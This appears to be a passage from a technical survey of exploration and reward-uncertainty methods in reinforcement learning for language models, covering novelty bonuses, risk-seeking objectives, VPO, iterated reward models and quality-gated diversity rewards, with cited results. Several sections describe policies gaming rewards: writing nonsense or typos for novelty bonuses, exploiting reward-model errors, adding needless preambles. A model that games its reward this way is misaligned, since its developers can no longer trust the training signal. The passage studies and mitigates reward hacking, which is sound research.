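Hidden states can, in principle, distinguish two routes to the same answer. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average a model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of a response to get a vector h. The bonus is proportional to

hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the responses sampled for the same prompt, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. Last-layer Bayesian reward models use nearly the same formula to estimate uncertainty. Their matrix summarizes the preference data, whereas this one summarizes what the policy has just written, so it measures novelty.

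Suppose λ = 1 and the policy samples eight responses. Seven have the same vector of length 1, and the eighth has a perpendicular vector of the same length. If we leave out a centering step that the researchers apply first, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of the same model trained without it. Ordinary training raised pass@k above the original model's for small k but lowered it for large k. The bonus removed that drop but gave somewhat lower pass rates for small k. It also led to solutions that the original model was less likely to write.

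They had to switch off their bonus for any question where every sampled response was wrong, because it hurt results there. A likely reason is the way their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation. If all eight responses in the example are wrong, their rewards differ only by the bonuses, and the division magnifies those differences. The odd response is then reinforced as strongly as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones would be, however small the bonus weight. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds its novelty bonus after this calculation, which leaves the signal from correct and incorrect answers intact.

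Some measures based on embeddings don't work. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorted reasoning traces into cells by their embeddings and counted visits to each cell, but most traces landed in the same cell or neighboring ones. Tuyls and colleagues may have avoided this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt, after subtracting their average embedding.

Dai and colleagues based their bonus on perplexity, which measures how improbable a response is under the policy. The bonus is the average of −log π over the response's tokens. Correct answers gain more if they are improbable, and wrong answers lose more if the policy assigned them high probability. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 20.8% to 23.3% and pass@16 from 41.9% to 48.5%.

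They also tested a bonus for disagreement among several networks that predict the final reward from a partial response. This bonus measures something closer to reward uncertainty than to novelty. With 16 networks, average accuracy over four test sets rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists further variants, including one that gives extra weight to correct responses with low probability.

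### Seeking the highest reward

A risk-seeking objective encourages exploration without measuring novelty at all. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward on each prompt with

(1/s) · log E_π[exp(s · r)],

where E_π is the average over the policy's responses. As s approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as s grows it approaches the highest reward that any of the policy's responses earns. It has the same form as the optimistic rule of Hahami and colleagues. But that rule averages over the possible rewards of one response, and this one averages over different responses whose rewards are known.

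This shifts training toward hard problems. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, then at s = 2 a small increase in the success rate raises the objective about four times as much on a problem the policy solves 10% of the time as on one it solves 90% of the time. Under the ordinary average, the two increases count equally.

In a test with 100 possible actions, Jiang and colleagues started the policy near an action worth 0.6 and far from the best action, worth 1.0. With ordinary training, the policy stayed at the action worth 0.6. With s of at least 4, it found the best action, although very large values of s slowed learning. For language models, s = 2 gave the best balance between pass@1 and pass@32. The table gives averages over six mathematics test sets, with GRPO as the ordinary training method.

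| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, risk-seeking | Pass@32, original | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% | 21.4% | 21.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% | 26.6% | 28.6% | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% | 27.7% | 30.3% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did less well. Its pass@32 on MATH-500 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after risk-seeking training, which recovered only about half of the loss. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a competing method that optimizes pass@k more directly had a higher pass@32 than risk-seeking training (51.0%) but a lower pass@1 (26.2%).

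Risk-seeking training also led the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give more distinct final answers. However, the objective does not directly reward variety, because a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as high as one that alternates among five. The added variety probably comes from putting less emphasis on problems the policy already solves, where ordinary training keeps making its preferred answer more likely.

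### How a novelty bonus fails

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. The easiest way to exploit a novelty bonus is to write nonsense. Most possible strings are nonsense, and a random string is new every time, so the bonus for it may never fade.

Tuyls and colleagues saw a version of this when they used their measure to choose among samples drawn at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. Choosing novel responses helped with every sampling method they tried except this one. They suspect that incoherent responses looked novel but were no more likely to be correct.

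Some of the summaries that Sun and colleagues print have similar flaws. The post being summarized was by a linguistics graduate considering further study in speech-language pathology. One of the five curiosity summaries contains the word "grearndschools", and another gives the writer's interest as "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology". Five samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but a bonus for every token except the most probable one can reward typing errors and invented details. Extending the bonus to all tokens was worse, leaving Gemma-2B's diversity about the same and cutting its reward score from 0.95 to 0.88.

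A policy could also earn a count bonus by reasoning as before and then writing an arbitrary number at the end. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* prevents this by excluding the final answer's tokens from the policy update, so the bonus can only change the reasoning that leads to the answer. A policy could still earn the bonus by giving the same rarely used answer in every sample of a batch. The penalty for repeats prevents this, but a policy could satisfy that penalty by cycling through the same eight wrong answers indefinitely.

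Dai and colleagues limit the damage by capping the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the reward. Suppose correct answers get 1, wrong answers get −1 and the cap is one third. The strangest wrong answer then gets −0.67, still far below the score of the most ordinary correct answer. This cap would not transfer well to reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores include an arbitrary constant that would make the cap partly arbitrary. A stricter safeguard, called a quality gate, gives the bonus only to responses that pass a separate check.

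Even when the text is well written, a novelty bonus can cause trouble if a learned reward model does the scoring. The bonus moves the policy toward unfamiliar responses, which the reward model often scores inaccurately. For this reason caution, the method of Yu and colleagues, subtracts the same kind of prediction error that curiosity adds. The bonus also compounds the reward model's errors. At β = 0.05, overestimating a response's reward by 0.2 raises its odds relative to an equally good alternative to 55 to 1, and adding a novelty bonus of 0.1 raises them to about 400 to 1.

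Risk-seeking objectives have the same weakness. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses score 1 and the other 1% exploit the reward model to score 3. At s = 2, the objective reinforces each exploit nearly nine times as strongly as ordinary training does, because it gives extra weight to rare high scores even when they are reward model errors.

The reasoning experiments avoid this problem because a program checks the answers. Their gains are therefore weak evidence about stories or advice, where no such program exists. Tuyls and colleagues describe exploring without checkable rewards while limiting reward hacking as an open problem. The curiosity experiments used a learned reward but had no separate gold reward model to show whether the bonus made over-optimization worse.

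### After the bonus is gone

All these bonuses apply only during training, so the models are tested without them. A harder test is to remove the bonus partway through training and then continue. Dai and colleagues did this with their perplexity bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base, comparing several schedules for its weight.

| Weight of the bonus | Average accuracy, four test sets | AIME 2024, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
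| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant throughout | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decline | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Cosine-shaped decline | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| High at first, then abruptly reduced | 50.6% | 48.5% |

The constant and abrupt schedules were identical early in training, so the difference between them comes from the later phase. The gains depended on removing the bonus. While it stayed on, the policy's entropy kept fluctuating and training did not settle. However, the figures come without margins of error, and the 9.5-point gap between the two schedules on AIME 2024 amounts to about three of the test's 30 problems.

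After the bonus ends, the ordinary reward continues to support these gains in finding correct answers, but it does not support variety among equally good answers. The optimal policy again depends only on the reward and the reference model, so further training can undo any extra variety the bonus created.

The count-based experiments give some evidence of this. The difference between the bonuses for two common answers shrinks as the counts grow, so the effect of this kind of bonus largely fades on its own. When Qwen-2.5-7B trained on an easier set of problems with the count bonus minus a constant, pass@32 fell from 63.6% at its best checkpoint to 57.8% at the end, slightly below the 59.3% the model reached without any bonus. With the penalty for repeats, which does not fade, pass@32 fell only from 62.9% to 61.0%. For summaries, the question remains open because Sun and colleagues did not test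 further training without the curiosity bonus.

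## Combining optimism and pessimism in one training process

Optimism raises the reward of an uncertain response and pessimism lowers it, but a developer can use them at different stages of one training process. The developer can be optimistic while raters can still correct the scores, and pessimistic after the last label is collected. Applying both at once has no effect, because adding a multiple of the uncertainty to a reward and then subtracting the same amount leaves the original reward.

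### An example with two responses

Suppose a reward model scores a familiar response, A, and an unusual one, B. The optimistic score is one standard deviation above the mean, and the pessimistic score is one below it.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| B, before new labels | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
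| B, if raters like it | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| B, if raters dislike it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A developer who is still collecting labels follows the optimistic scores and shows raters B, the unusual response. A developer who has to stop now follows the pessimistic scores and chooses A. If the raters like B, its pessimistic score rises above A's, and the pessimistic scores then favor B. If they dislike B, both rules choose A.

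If A's reward were known exactly, reducing B's standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.2 would take about 96 direct comparisons. A reward model that generalizes from similar responses would need fewer.

The new labels can make B likely, but they don't make the final policy varied. At β = 0.05, with A and B equally likely under the reference model, the pessimistic scores make A about 9 million times as likely as B before the new labels. If the raters like B, the new labels make B 55 times as likely as A.

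The plan also fails if B's uncertainty comes from disagreement among raters and the estimator includes that disagreement. The standard deviation then stays near 1.0 no matter how many labels the developer collects. The developer keeps paying for labels on B and still rejects it at the end. Both stages therefore need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone.

### Exploring with one score and training on another

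The online method of Asghari and colleagues already separates data collection from policy training. It uses its 100 small networks only to choose which pair of responses to label. The policy trains on a single best estimate of the reward from a separate part of the reward model, so uncertain responses get neither a bonus nor a penalty.

For each response in a pair, the training signal is the predicted probability that it beats the other, minus one half, plus a small positive constant. Without the constant, performance collapsed partway through training. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

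A developer could switch to a pessimistic score for the last stage without training new networks, since the ensemble already exists. Asghari and colleagues did not try this. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains a policy on pessimistic rewards from a fixed dataset and treats online label collection as a separate, more expensive setting.

### VPO: one term with two signs

The best-known attempt to put both policies in one formula dates from 2024. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, fit the reward model by minimizing

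ℓ(r) − s · α · J*(r),

where ℓ(r) measures how badly the reward function r fits the labels, and α sets the strength of the extra term. J*(r) is the best value any policy could reach under r, after the KL penalty. The sign s is +1 when new labels will arrive and −1 when the dataset is fixed.

Many reward functions fit the labels about equally well. With s = +1, training favors one that gives a high value. Chen and colleagues explain that this overestimates uncertain rewards. With s = −1, training favors one under which even the best policy does poorly.

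J*(r) is the bonus that cancels out if the constant in each prompt's rewards is left free. VPO fixes the constant by requiring rewards to average zero over a chosen set of calibration responses. For the optimal policy, r − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every response to a prompt, and the average of that value over prompts is J*(r). One can therefore compute it by averaging over the calibration responses, where r averages zero:

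J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π/π_ref)].

Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, turns the whole objective into

L_DPO + s · αβ · E_cal[log π(y)],

apart from a constant. The online version pushes the policy away from the calibration responses, and the offline version pulls it toward them.

If the calibration responses come from the reference model, VPO's online term is the same as SELM's bonus. This bonus can favor a policy that mostly gives one of two good answers over one that keeps the reference model's even split. The pessimistic sign reverses that preference, so pessimism in VPO protects variety that the reference model already has. Optimism helps the policy find responses that the reference model rarely writes.

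Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with three language models. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. Each question has one correct answer, so the test doesn't measure variety.

They tested the optimistic version on Reddit summaries, with a larger language model as the rater. Its win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. The larger of two values of α did better in direct comparisons. They suspect that the more varied data slowed learning at first.

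They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for three rounds and compared the results with published figures for DPO. The AlpacaEval scores below are win rates corrected for length.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

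VPO had lost its lead on AlpacaEval by the second round. Li and colleagues retested it in 2025 and found win rates of 78.57% for VPO and 78.42% for DPO on Mistral, and 71.61% for VPO and 73.11% for DPO on Llama 3, so the case for the optimistic sign is weak in practice.

VPO's theoretical guarantee for online training has a similar problem, because it contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward model's weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.05, the factor is about 3.6 billion. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticizes this kind of exponential dependence and proposes a sampling scheme that avoids it.

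Cen and colleagues used the two signs in separate runs, on different tasks. A developer could instead explore with s = +1, then finish training with s = −1 on all the labels collected. Calibration responses from the original reference model would pull the policy back toward what it wrote before exploring. Using responses that raters preferred during exploration would instead help the policy keep what it had found.

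### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Repeated retraining is the simplest way to correct a reward model's mistakes with new labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they labeled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again.

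Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains leveled off after three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, when the policy restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the pooled labels from every round worked best.

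Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from all the rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the minimum both worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to pooling the labels.

Taking the minimum is a form of pessimism, so this experiment combined pessimism with new labels. It did not include optimism, because the labeled responses were ordinary samples from the policy. Including old reward models in the minimum also has a drawback for unusual responses. If the first round's model scores B at −0.1 and the newest scores it at 1.1, the minimum is still −0.1, so the new labels don't change B's score. Applying pessimism to an ensemble retrained on all the labels avoids this.

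The starting point of each round also affects diversity. When the policy continued from the previous round, its entropy fell, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. This suits a two-stage plan because the developer can discard the exploring policy, keep its labels, and start the final policy with whatever variety the fine-tuned model has.

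*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that a fixed reward model makes reward hacking worse, so it adjusts the reward model at every step of policy training, using the policy's own responses. The adjustment is self-supervised, so it does not add the outside judgment that makes optimism safe. If the reward model overrates a formula, its own scores may not reveal the mistake.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to periodically review the policy's responses and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every response. In counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and gave better results.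 The gains held even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so retraining alone may not be enough.

These penalties could discourage unusual responses less than an uncertainty penalty does, because they target a specific fault rather than unfamiliarity. They could also penalize a formulaic style of response that every member of an ensemble overrates.

### Paying for diversity only above a quality threshold

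A quality gate combines exploration and caution within a single reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which gives a response a diversity reward only if its reward model score reaches a threshold. For each prompt, the original model writes five responses, and the threshold is

lowest score + α · (highest score − average score).

If the five scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt shifts the threshold by the same amount, so the arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry rewards don't change which scores are above it.

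During training, the policy answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3." The diversity reward is the distance in meaning between a response and its nearest neighbor among the other five. Every response also gets a quality reward, which levels off once the score is well above the threshold, so the policy gains little by raising the score further. Further penalties discourage excessive length, mixed languages and formatting tricks.

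When Qwen3-8B answered without a reasoning step, training raised its average embedding distance on held-out open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest competing method. Its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades after training, up from about 18 before.

A comparison of reward designs shows what the gate contributes. The models in this comparison trained for less time than the main model, which probably explains their smaller gain in diversity.

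| Training reward | Accuracy, no role given | Accuracy, roles given | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Gated diversity (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

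Simply adding the two rewards worked at a weight of 1 but failed badly at 10. MoDA used a weight of 100 without losing accuracy.

The gate doesn't guarantee quality on open-ended tasks. When Qwen3-8B used its reasoning step, embedding distance on the creative benchmark NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The reward model also favors long answers, and one of the other models learned to add needless preambles. A response that the reward model overrates can pass the gate and also receive the diversity reward.

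### A gate with a pessimistic score

MoDA's gate uses the plain score of one reward model. Replacing that score with a pessimistic one would block some overrated responses, but could also block the unusual ones that the diversity reward is meant to encourage.

If the threshold is 0.6 in plain scores, A and B from the first example both pass, with means of 1.0 and 0.9. If the developer instead uses pessimistic scores throughout, and the five responses that set the threshold have the same standard deviation as A, the threshold falls to 0.3. A still passes with 0.7, but B fails with −0.1.

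If B fails and the other five responses pass, each 0.05 from its nearest neighbor, those five would each earn a 5-point bonus at a weight of 100, while B would earn none. MoDA trains with GRPO, which compares each response with the group's average, so training would make B less likely.

A fairly small number of labels could fix this. B passes once its standard deviation falls to 0.6, which takes about seven direct comparisons if its mean stays at 0.9 and the comparison response's reward is known. Showing that a response is good enough to pass a threshold takes far fewer labels than showing that it is better than A.

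A developer could also use a different gate at each stage. An optimistic gate during label collection would admit B, with its score of 1.9, so that the policy writes it and raters can judge it. A pessimistic gate in the final stage would then admit only the unusual responses that the labels support. Neither gate would stop a formula that all the reward models overrate by the same amount.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

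| Combination | Tested on language models | Diversity of final outputs measured |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty chooses the labels, policy trains on the best estimate | Yes, by Asghari and colleagues | No |
| VPO with one sign per run | Yes, by Cen and colleagues | No |
| New labels each round, policy trains on the minimum over rounds | Yes, by Wolf and colleagues | No |
| Diversity reward with a gate on the plain score | Yes, in *Forty Shades of Blue* | Yes |
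| Optimistic labeling, then pessimistic final training | Apparently not | – |
| Diversity reward with a gate on a pessimistic score | Apparently not | – |

The derivation by Hahami and colleagues covers both optimism and pessimism but includes no experiments. In the closest test of combining an uncertainty penalty with a diversity reward, He and colleagues applied GARDO to image generation, with no new labels added during training.
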